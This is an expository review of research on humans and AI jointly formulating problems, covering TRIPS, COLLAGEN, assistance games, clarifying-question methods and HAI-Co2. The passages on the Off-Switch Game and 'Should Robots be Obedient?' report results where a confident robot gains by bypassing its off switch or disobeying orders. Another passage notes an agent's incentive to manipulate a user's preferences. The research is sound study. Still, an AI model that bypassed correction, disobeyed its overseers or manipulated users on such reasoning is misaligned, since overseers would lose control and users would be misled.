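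| 4 | The agent accepts her reason. It reports that many of the patients who missed a visit had phoned beforehand, and asks why. | Objective: fewer missed appointments. Recipe: none (reminder texts judged redundant) | Situation: these patients phoned first, for an unknown reason |
| 5 | The manager asks the receptionists and answers that the patients wanted to cancel but the line was busy. She proposes aiming for fewer unfilled slots instead. | Objective: fewer missed appointments. Recipe: none. Situation: these patients phoned first | Situation: they wanted to cancel and the line was busy. Objective: replace the old one with fewer unfilled slots |
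| 6 | The agent agrees. It proposes a message that patients can answer to cancel, and offering the slot to the next person on the waiting list. | Objective: fewer unfilled slots. Recipe: none. Situation: these patients phoned to cancel and the line was busy | Recipe: cancellation message and offers. Resource: waiting list |
| 7 | The manager agrees. | Objective: fewer unfilled slots. Recipe: cancellation message and offers. Resource: waiting list. Situation: as after turn 6 | None |

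After the manager refuses the reminder texts in turn 3, they stay in the joint state as an option the partners considered, and the reason for refusing them becomes part of that state once the agent accepts it. The model ties each evaluation to the decision it was made for, so that reason applies to the old objective. The partners could therefore reconsider reminders as a way to fill slots without contradicting themselves.

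After turn 5 the manager wants something new, but the joint objective has not changed. The agent could still object, for example if the clinic's funding depended on the number of missed appointments. The two would then have to discuss which measure matters more. If the agent has misheard her, it will keep trying to reduce missed appointments, and anyone who inspects its record can see why.

Suppose that in turn 7 the manager had answered, "Yes, but the message mustn't name the department." In the model, this would count as continuing the proposal because it adds a constraint. Neither partner would be committed to the recipe until the agent accepted it with the new condition.

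### TRIPS and its successors

Allen's group had already been building spoken planning systems. One aim of TRAINS, according to the University of Rochester's *The TRAINS Project*, was to build a series of robust prototypes that untrained people could use. TRAINS was followed by TRIPS, The Rochester Interactive Planning System. In its best-known task, a person and the system plan the evacuation of a fictitious island, Pacifica, before a hurricane arrives. They talk and share a map of the routes, a timeline of the plan, and charts of the vehicles and the people still waiting.

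Allen and Ferguson, in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, explain how TRIPS determined what a remark was meant to change. "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss?" might introduce a goal, extend a plan or replace part of one. Unless the wording suggested otherwise, TRIPS first tried to interpret a remark as extending the current plan, then as modifying it, and only as a last resort as introducing a new goal. This order suits an evacuation, where the goal rarely changes, but would suit the clinic less well because the most useful remark there replaced the goal.

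TRIPS distinguished changing a plan from dropping its goal. If the user said "Don't send the truck to Abyss", the system kept the goal of rescuing the people there and looked for another way to do it. If the user said "Forget about the people at Abyss", the system dropped both the goal and the plan. The planner also changed the plan as little as possible at each step, because computing a new best plan after every remark would confuse the user.

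At demonstrations of TRIPS, Ferguson and Allen (1999) encouraged visitors to try the system with only rudimentary guidance. Allen and Ferguson later judged that untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful evacuation plan, though generally no faster than they would have with another person who had the same information. One major cause of failure was users suggesting an action without ever mentioning its purpose. TRIPS could not infer the goal, so it could not make some of the later changes they asked for.

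These are the developers' own judgments of a prototype, and the task made the problem easy to formulate. Ferguson and Allen write in *The Pacifica Domain* that they chose the task partly because both the task and the point at which the user has completed it are clear. They could also make the problems too hard for TRIPS to solve alone. The results are therefore better evidence about planning together toward a given goal than about working out what the goal should be.

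Allen and Ferguson hoped that within five years an untrained user working with the system would solve problems faster and better than two people. Later systems instead moved into new domains, including building structures out of blocks, modeling biological processes and editing musical scores. *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving*, by Allen, Teng and Galescu, is a later account of this work. It is undated but seems to be from about 2018, since its sample conversation treats 2019 as next year. According to Allen and colleagues, nobody had implemented the collaborative problem-solving model directly before, and each earlier system used a version its developers had written for one application.

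Their new system, CWMS, helps analysts set up and run simulations of crops, trade and food supply. One component proposes an interpretation of what the user said, and the system adopts it only if another component finds that it makes sense at that point in the task. In the sample conversation, a user asks for an analysis of food insecurity in Sudan. The system proposes measuring it by child malnourishment, and the user agrees. The system estimates that 39% of children are malnourished, and that the percentage would rise by 5% in a year of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that alters weather elsewhere. When the user asks what could reduce the increase, the system displays the causes it has stored. The user picks the planting date, and the simulations favor planting one week earlier than usual.

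Here the machine helped formulate the problem by proposing what "food insecurity" would mean for the analysis. It chose child malnourishment because one of its simulation programs could calculate it. An analyst who cared more about food prices or migration would have had to object in the second turn. Licklider found that clerical feasibility had influenced which problems he took on, and computational feasibility had a similar influence here.

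### COLLAGEN and shared plans

COLLAGEN, which Charles Rich and Candace Sidner developed from the late 1990s, is a framework based on the theory of shared plans. It is used to build assistants that work alongside a person in a software application and perform some of the actions themselves. According to Blaylock and colleagues, it avoids much of the difficulty of understanding language by offering the user a list of things to say, which depends on the state of the task. "Let's do X" chooses a task, "How do I...?" breaks a step down, and "Where are we?" asks for a summary.

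Blaylock and colleagues had two main objections to shared plans as a model of conversation. The theory covers how partners make a plan together, but not how they collaborate while carrying it out. It also describes planning in steps that may each take many remarks, such as a group filling in the details of a recipe, whereas a dialogue system has to know what a single remark does. Beyond these objections, the theory assumes that the partners have already chosen an overall goal, so it has no operation for the manager's fifth turn. Blaylock and colleagues regarded their own model as compatible with shared plans, adding finer detail and the choice of goals. They conceded that their model was weaker on what partners must believe and intend.

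COLLAGEN's menu made misunderstandings unlikely, but users could only propose what was on it. TRIPS let people say whatever they liked, but the system might misinterpret them.

### The limits of hand-built models

Users of Ferguson and Allen's office assistant could speak freely, but the system treated a proposed goal as sensible only if it matched the description of a task it knew. At the clinic, an agent built this way could switch from the old objective to filling the empty slots only if a developer had already described that task. Planning was more flexible, since Allen and Ferguson wanted users to be able to lead the system to plans it could not have found on its own.

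CWMS reduced the work of moving to a new domain, but its developers still had to build by hand the vocabulary that connected its simulation programs. Its language understanding relied on a large grammar, about 4,000 concepts and nearly a hundred handwritten rules for recognizing indirect requests such as "Can you open the door?" Allen and colleagues called it only a prototype.

In a running system, the "joint" state is also the machine's record of what it infers the partners have agreed. When the user responded to the 39% estimate by asking about El Niño, CWMS treated the estimate as accepted. People often show acceptance by moving on like this, but she may not have accepted it. If the record is wrong, the partners are working from different versions of the problem, and the person can correct the record only if she can see it. TRIPS helped by displaying the plan as a map and a timeline.

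### What changed with language models

Language models removed much of the difficulty that occupied Allen's group. A chatbot built on one can follow indirect requests without a handwritten rule for each, and often guess the purpose behind a suggested action. It can also discuss unfilled slots at a clinic even if nobody has written a task description for that clinic. These abilities let far more people formulate a problem with a machine in their own words.

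Most chatbots keep no separate record of the state of the problem. The model generates each reply from the text of the conversation, sometimes along with notes from earlier sessions. After the manager's fifth turn, that text contains the old goal, the refused reminder and the new goal, but nothing marks the old goal as abandoned or the new one as adopted. The model has to work out which goal is current for every reply, and in a long conversation it may return to one that the partners dropped. A reply such as "Great idea!" may also read as acceptance without committing the system to anything.

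The manager can ask the chatbot to list what they have agreed, and the list may well be correct. But the list is just another generated reply, whereas the record in the Rochester model determines what the system does next. Coding agents that work from a written plan or specification partly restore this role, and some researchers now propose storing the goals explicitly as well. A file the agent writes alone still differs from the model's joint state, where nothing counts as agreed until the other partner has accepted it.

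## When the machine must learn a goal the person already has

In the Rochester model, a goal becomes joint when one partner proposes it and the other accepts. Often, though, the person already has a goal but has left part of it unsaid. Suppose the clinic manager tells her agent to move Friday's clinic to Monday. She knows whether she means the Monday before or the Monday after, but the agent doesn't. They don't need to negotiate the goal, but the agent has to find out which day she wants and judge whether a question is worth her time.

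An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person whose goal it must learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by modifying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act, assumes the behavior is nearly optimal, and infers the reward (a numerical score for outcomes) that the behavior maximizes. The older technique has two drawbacks. First, the program could adopt the person's goal as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee might try to get coffee for itself instead of learning that the person wants it. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently has no reason to show the robot where the spare coffee is, which makes her a poor teacher.

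Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person and the machine two players in one game. It consists of:

- a set S of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player (Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot);
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, the part of the reward that describes what the person wants. Only she observes θ, and it never changes;
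- the probabilities P₀ of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. The machine keeps a belief, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it after every action the person takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can act optimally using only this belief and the current state.

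### Why the person teaches

Because the reward is shared, the person gains when the machine understands her better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

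Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she considers only her own turn concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

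Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

### When the machine should ask

The machine can also learn by asking. Suppose the clinic's agent gains 1 if it picks the right Monday and loses 1 if it picks the wrong one. Asking the manager a question subtracts 0.1 for her time, and she always answers correctly. If the agent gives the likelier Monday probability p, acting at once yields p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Asking yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whatever p is.

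| Confidence (p) | Acting at once | Asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 97% | 0.94 | 0.90 | Act |

If asking a question reduces the payoff by c, asking is better when 1 − c > 2p − 1, which simplifies to c < 2(1 − p). Here 1 − p is the chance of a mistake without asking, and 2 is the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong.

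That difference depends on the task. Suppose moving the clinic also sends 40 patients a text with the new date, so choosing the wrong Monday loses 9 instead of 1. The rule becomes c < 10(1 − p), and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. At 97%, acting now has an expected value of only 0.70.

An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will therefore ask too much on some tasks and too little on others. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form of the rule to language models. The model estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages these estimates, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks the question when the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing an animal (worth 1), diagnosing an illness (worth 10), recommending flights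 and online shopping. Without tuning, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

The general rule also implies that a question is useless, however easy to ask, if no answer would change what the agent does. Say the manager is distracted and names the right Monday only 90% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure should keep its choice even if she names the other one, because the odds would still be about two to one in its favor. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test AI agents. Each agent plans with incomplete records and can question someone who has the missing facts, while a solver calculates how much worse the plan would be without each fact.

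### Acting first, or waiting

Sometimes it is better for the agent to act and let the person correct a mistake. If the agent shows the manager a draft calendar before any texts go out, and fixing a wrong Monday lowers the payoff by only 0.2, then acting at 60% confidence has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, slightly better than asking.

The agent can also wait for her decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzes a robot that can act directly, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether it goes ahead. With the original clinic figures and 60% confidence, acting directly has an expected value of 0.2 and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6, because the manager lets the right change through and stops the wrong one. If she decides wrongly with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 0.6 − e, which is better than acting as long as e is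 below 0.4. But for an agent that is certain it is right, the expected value is 1 for acting and 1 − e for waiting, so any chance that she errs is a reason to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person first communicates her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

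Waiting to learn the goal has a drawback when the person is already at work. In a task from *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble two colored blocks and has to guess which two the person wants. If it waits too long, there is little left to help with, but a wrong guess early on sets the work back.

### Assistance games at larger scale

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game is set in the video game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house from blocks, but only the person sees the blueprint. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes adds 1 to the score, and each mistake subtracts 1. The assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but it cannot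 speak, so it has to learn the goal from what the person does.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated predicting the goal from choosing an action. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, uses these predictions to simulate possible actions and choose among them.

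In simulation, a model of a person building alone needed about 245 block actions. With the new assistant it needed about 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper built only 3% and saved about four actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also used significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant sometimes seemed to infer what the person intended. After it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks as well.

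This study was small and used a game that showed every participant the goal on screen. Work in 2026 has moved to requests in ordinary language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model lists several guesses about what the user means and weighs them. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks only if asking is worth more than acting. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

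When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, as the draft calendar example would suggest. Standard reasoning models, by contrast, asked for less clarification as they reasoned more, apparently because the extra effort went into composing a better answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, and they have not yet tested it with real users.

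Finding out what someone wants is difficult for people too. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models ambiguous requests and let them interact with a simulated user. The models identified the intended task 22% to 32% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the same position.

### If the goal is not fixed

In the original game, θ never changes and comes from a set the designer defines in advance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the designer, instead of specifying a reward, must then specify probabilities over all possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues could use a dataset of houses people had built in Minecraft, but nobody has a comparable dataset of what clinic managers want.

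Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink. In their example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients" and later wants a vanilla cake for 12 without dairy. Because of this flexibility, they can no longer claim that the assistant's choices are optimal.

Other researchers keep the mathematics and relax the assumption only partly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preferences change from round to round. They prove that a person and an assistant who follow their methods will, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture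 about computation is false. The guarantee requires the preferences to follow a schedule fixed before the game starts. If preferences can respond to the interaction, as they do in conversation, they show that learning to assist optimally faces fundamental limits.

An assistant that can influence a person's preferences also has an incentive to change them. An agent rewarded for satisfying the manager could raise its score by persuading her to expect less. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of how a system should behave in such cases. Each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

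### If the person is not rational, or the model of her is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. If the person always gives the best order, the robot does best by always obeying. If she sometimes errs, a robot that infers her preferences from all her orders does better by occasionally disobeying. When she is more erratic, the robot takes longer to learn what she wants but eventually gains more by disobeying.

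This result depends on the robot having the right model of the manager. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should. Suppose the manager refuses to open the clinic at 8 a.m. because her receptionist has to take a child to school. A scheduling agent that knows only about patients and rooms may treat her refusal as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring toward a more complex model.

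People may also still be learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people try several options to see which gives the highest reward. An assistant that treated their early choices as nearly optimal could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a person building a house in Minecraft. Some assumed a rational person who pursues the goal as efficiently as possible, which is convenient for the theory. These models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. They also predicted human actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that only copied recorded human play were too slow. Models that combined copying with planning matched the pace of real builders and produced the best assistants.

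A model must also specify whether the person is trying to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which two blocks are already stacked, the person adds one, and the robot adds the last. The person wants either a low shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall one, with one beside it and one on top. Suppose she wants the low shape, but the robot is 80% confident that she wants the tall one. She puts her block beside the stack. A literal robot assumes that she is only building, so it expects this move from everyone who wants the low shape and from half of those who want the tall one. Its belief in the low shape rises from 20% to only 33%, so it puts its block on top. Putting her own block on top would also rule out the low shape, so neither move gets her what she wants.

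A robot that expects to be taught infers that a person who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top, since only the tall shape has one there. It concludes that she wants the low shape and finishes it. Her move signaled her goal without setting back the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal can be signaled this way, one round of such reasoning leads to the best possible play.

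But the person has to know the signal. Someone who wants the tall shape and casually starts with the side block would now get the low one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that this mistake is worse than the reverse. A robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching always does worse than a robot that takes a teaching person's actions literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot gives the person a way to reach any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. This is an advantage for a practiced user but little help to someone who has just met the robot.

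### Discovery and joint formulation

In an assistance game, the person and the machine work out a solution together. Each adjusts to what the other does, and the person's teaching and the machine's questions build common ground about what the person wants. But they don't formulate the problem together, because the person's goal, θ, is fixed before the first move. A question can only bring out something the person already knew. The game therefore suits gap-filling questions like those OSFoundry's agent asks.

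The clinic's cancellation message is harder to classify. When the manager said that the message must not name the department, the agent discovered a constraint that she already had. Her change from missed appointments to unfilled slots could also be discovery, if she had wanted full slots all along and had described that goal poorly as "missed appointments". On that reading, θ never changed, and both partners only learned something about the clinic from the busy phone line.

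But the game also requires her to know θ well enough to act on it and teach it, and until the agent asked about the phone calls, she would have accepted the reminder program. If every change of mind is taken to reveal a deeper goal that was there from the start, no behavior could count against the model, and the model would not help the agent decide what to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which assumes that the person already has a purpose.

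## When the goal forms during the work

In an assistance game, the person knows her goal before the first move. Research on decision making suggests that people often have no settled goal to reveal, and that they form their preferences as they are asked about them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews about two decades of this work and opens with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. The person in an assistance game resembles the second umpire because she already knows θ, while Slovic's view is closest to the third umpire's.

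### Preferences that depend on the question

In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Participants chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet then put a higher price on the long shot.

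The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They controlled for possible flaws, such as weak incentives and the fact that psychologists had run the study, but the reversals persisted. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed about 90% of the reversals to the change in how the researchers asked, probably because naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. When some prizes were not money, such as a week's movie pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

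Two other groups eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Choosing between bets is also very different from deciding what a clinic should achieve. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied a task closer to ordinary work, in which nine practitioners wrote automatic tests for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. As they graded its outputs, they redefined their criteria and added new ones, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. While grading, one participant found rules that were missing from the model's instructions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) observes that people still discover their criteria by looking at outputs, while many evaluation tools require the criteria in advance.

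### HAI-Co2: searching while the objective changes

*Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes HAI-Co2, short for human-AI co-construction, a framework in which an expert and an AI agent develop a solution and its objective at the same time, as equal partners with different strengths. It is meant for complex expert work such as writing software, not for problems with a complete specification that a machine can check, such as winning at Go, or for jobs where a person only hands out subtasks, such as clearing an inbox.

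The first part of the framework is a *construction space*, the set of all candidate solutions, including unfinished ones. It has several levels, X₀, X₁, …, X_J, from the most abstract to the most concrete. For software, X₀ might contain descriptions in words, X₁ diagrams of a program's structure, and X₂ the programs themselves. A map fⱼ takes each candidate on level j to its abstraction on the level above, for instance a program to the diagram it implements. In the other direction, one abstract candidate x′ has many possible refinements:

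fⱼ⁻¹(x′) = {x ∈ Xⱼ : fⱼ(x) = x′}

A single description of the clinic's cancellation service could lead to hundreds of different programs, so each step toward a specific program involves choices that the description doesn't settle.

The second part is a utility, Uᵗ(x), which represents how good candidate x is at time t. It combines measures such as a program's running time and memory use. It also includes hard constraints, such as requiring that the program compile, and soft ones, such as preferring shorter code. Unlike θ in an assistance game, the utility changes as the partners revise their goals. It reflects both the expert's judgment of quality and what the agent has contributed about which solutions are better. Neither partner knows it directly, so even the expert learns what she values partly from her reactions to drafts.

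The agent works with an estimate of the utility, Ûᵗ, which it learns from three kinds of evidence:

- **Choices.** If the expert prefers candidate A to candidate B, the estimate should rank A higher.
- **Comments.** She can say in ordinary language what she likes, or what is missing.
- **Edits.** If she changes x into x′, she presumably values x′ more. Dutta and colleagues treat the difference Uᵗ(x′) − Uᵗ(x) as the preference that the edit expresses, and suggest that the agent learn which kinds of change tend to produce such gains.

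The third part is a search. At each step, the agent modifies the current candidate, moves to a more abstract or more concrete level, or asks a question. It tries both to find a candidate with a high estimated utility and to improve the estimate, and these aims can conflict. For example, the agent may learn less from showing the expert the draft they will probably like best than from showing them two very different drafts.

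To search on an abstract level, the agent also needs a value for candidates that aren't finished products. The framework derives this value from the concrete versions:

Uᵗ(x′) = α({Uᵗ(x) : fⱼ(x) = x′})

Here α is any suitable way of combining the values. Suppose a description of the clinic's service allows three programs with utilities of 9, 5 and 1. The description is worth 9 if α takes the maximum and 5 if it takes the average. Using the maximum makes sense only if the agent can reliably find the best program.

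A changing utility makes learning harder than it is in an assistance game. Once the clinic manager cares about unfilled slots, her earlier refusal of reminder texts is weak evidence of what she wants, though it was accurate when she made it. An agent that gives it full weight will be misled. Dutta and colleagues don't specify how the utility changes over time, so their framework doesn't give the agent a way to identify outdated evidence.

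### The pendulum example

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the framework with a user who wants Python software that simulates a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Several components, all of them prompts to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, take the request through the three levels:

1. One component writes two specifications, each a list of the parts the software should have. The first has seven parts and the second has five.
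2. The user prefers the first. She deletes the parts for utilities and for configuration settings, and adds one for handling and logging errors.
3. A second component turns these actions into five written rules. One is that she wants an error-handling part, and another is that she prefers a detailed, modular design.
4. The first component uses the rules to write two new specifications, and she chooses one.
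5. A third component draws four diagrams of software that would fit the specification. They use UML, a standard notation for the structure of programs. A language model compares the diagrams in pairs, judging them by the specification and the rules, until two remain.
6. A fourth component writes a program from each diagram. The user runs both, picks one and comments on errors or new requirements, and the next round begins.

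The levels let her intervene where it takes the least effort. She can correct the specification before any code exists, or wait and react to a working program. Because the diagram divides the software into separate parts, she can later replace the numerical method without changing the rest.

The third step is the weakest because its rule about a detailed, modular design rests on one choice between two lists. The user may have picked the longer list only because it included a part for analysis and reporting, and she can correct such a rule only if she sees it. The goal also changes less in this example than the framework allows. The user settles many requirements along the way, but she wants a pendulum simulation throughout, and neither partner questions its purpose.

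Dutta and colleagues present this as an illustration. They did not build the structure that defines which candidates are neighbors, a dedicated utility function, or a way to extract preferences from real participants. They asked 14 doctoral students in language processing to compare a recorded conversation between a user and this system with one between a user and plain GPT-4 Turbo. Twelve thought the new system captured the user's initial preferences better, and 11 thought it adapted better when the preferences changed. But the students only read conversations about one program, and the researchers say they did not intend a systematic evaluation. The comparison doesn't show whether two partners working this way arrive at a better objective. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and some of the faults they describe, such as ignoring explicit instructions, are a poor guide to current coding agents.

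Agents still struggle to keep up with a changing goal, though. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, converted existing one-message tasks into conversations in which the user reveals, revises and sometimes redirects the request, and scored them as before. Performance dropped substantially across model families. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), agents succeeded less often when the user's intent shifted partway through. The shifts also used up more of the user's patience, even with an agent that never asked questions, because they overturned commitments the agent had already made. The agents in these tests only had to follow changes introduced by the test, whereas under HAI-Co2 an agent should help bring about useful changes.

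### Target emergence

Dutta and colleagues' main argument for cooperation is that AI systems cannot yet solve complex expert problems alone. That argument weakens as AI improves. Fourati and colleagues, three of whom also worked on HAI-Co2, think *target emergence* is another reason to cooperate, one that does not depend on AI's limitations. In target emergence, the target becomes definite, or changes, during the interaction.

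The formal version of their theory tracks four things in each round t: the target Gₜ, the procedure Eₜ, the product Xₜ, and the person's evaluation of all three, Sₜ. For their example of the coffee-shop image, the rounds might run like this:

| Round | Target | Procedure | Image | User's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modern coffee shop | One image at a time | A dim room of steel and glass | Right idea, too dark |
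| 2 | A modern coffee shop | One image at a time | The same room, brighter | Better, but he wants to compare options |
| 3 | A modern coffee shop | Several rough versions first | Four rooms from different angles | Good pictures of a place he doesn't want |
| 4 | A warm neighborhood café | Several rough versions first | Four small rooms with lamps and old chairs | He likes both the idea and the images |

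In round 3, the user rejects the target even though the images meet it. A system that measured only how well its images matched the request would detect no problem.

In ordinary optimization, the first target, G₀, stays in force and only the product improves. Fourati and colleagues replace this with an update rule:

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ_G(Hₜ)

Hₜ is the history up to round t, including earlier targets, products, procedures and evaluations, both partners' actions, and unobserved influences. Under the rule, the next target may depend on everything in this history, so knowing G₀ may not be enough to work it out. Fourati and colleagues put no conditions on Φ_G, so the equation describes a possibility, not a prediction about any particular conversation.

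They distinguish three ways in which a target can emerge:

- A target is *revealed* when the person already had it but hadn't communicated it. The clinic manager knew that some patients share a phone, and the cancellation message prompted her to mention it. A longtime receptionist would have left out the department's name without being told, so some targets need revealing only because the AI system lacks the context that a colleague has.
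- A target is *refined* when it becomes more specific without changing direction. The aim of filling slots might become an aim of filling them at least two hours ahead, so that patients have time to travel.
- A target is *constituted* when the interaction forms or replaces the standard itself. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a designer who starts out wanting a minimalist look, explores some alternatives, and ends up judging every design by how accessible it is.

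To describe where such a process can lead, Fourati and colleagues define the change in the target each round as Δₜ = D(Gₜ, Gₜ₊₁), where D is some measure of the difference between two targets, and average it over recent rounds. The process has converged when this average stays low and the person endorses the target, the procedure and the product. If the average stays high, the partners are still exploring, which may be what a design project needs. The target can also settle while the person remains unhappy, which Fourati and colleagues call stable dissatisfaction. The remedy then depends on whether she dislikes the target, the procedure or the product. Finally, she may branch off toward a different target even though the current product is good, as the user does after round 3. This vocabulary is useful for describing a project, but they offer no way to measure D.

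Target emergence is a feature of certain tasks, and HAI-Co2 is one way of organizing work on them. A person's standards may change even if she only accepts or rejects a series of drafts. Partners could also use every part of HAI-Co2 on an objective that was clear from the start, and no target would emerge.

### The argument that people will still have to take part

Fourati and colleagues give three grounds for human participation:

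| Ground | Example | If AI systems became better than people at everything |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | An AI system finds promising recipes, and people taste the results | It would probably disappear, unless useful differences remained |
| The value of taking part | A physician answers for a treatment, and a student works through a proof to learn from it | It would remain as long as people valued taking part |
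| Emergence | A user discovers what image he wants by looking at images | It would remain |

They consider the third ground the strongest because it doesn't depend on AI's weaknesses or on whether people enjoy or value the work. They don't set the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. In some tasks, the standard of success is not fully settled when the work begins.
2. In some of these tasks, the person's standard forms through her engagement with drafts, comparisons and proposals, and would not have formed in the same way without it.
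3. A result succeeds at such a task only if it meets a standard that she endorses.
4. These are facts about the task and the person, so they would remain true however capable AI became.
5. Such tasks therefore cannot succeed without her engagement, however capable AI becomes.

The third premise limits the argument to what Fourati and colleagues call human-driven targets, which rest on the participant's own evaluation. It is plausible for a picture someone will hang on his wall, but much less so for a vaccine, which either prevents the disease or doesn't, whatever its developers think of it. Fourati and colleagues accept that routine tasks such as transcribing speech or sorting records need little or no such engagement. They also expect AI to take over much of the remaining work once a target has settled, so a designer might explore a concept with an AI system and then leave the implementation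 to it.

The conclusion also leaves open how much the person has to do. On this account, participation can range from sustained collaboration to occasional approval, such as looking at twenty images and clicking on one.

### Could a machine guess the target?

The simplest objection is that a capable enough AI system would infer what people want. Fourati and colleagues agree that this would reduce the need for interaction when someone has a stable goal but has described it badly. However, they reply that predicting what a person would endorse, given her current preferences, is different from the process by which she forms new ones.

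*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested how well AI agents could predict participants' choices about risk from a record of their earlier choices. The agents' answers to new questions matched the participants' own about 99% of the time on easy questions and about 70% of the time on harder ones. Two well-chosen earlier answers were enough for an agent to do as well, on average, as one working from the participant's written instructions. Agents can therefore infer preferences quite well from little behavioral data. The mismatches on about 30% of the hard questions may mean that the agents lacked information, or that some participants had no settled preference to predict, and the match rate can't distinguish these.

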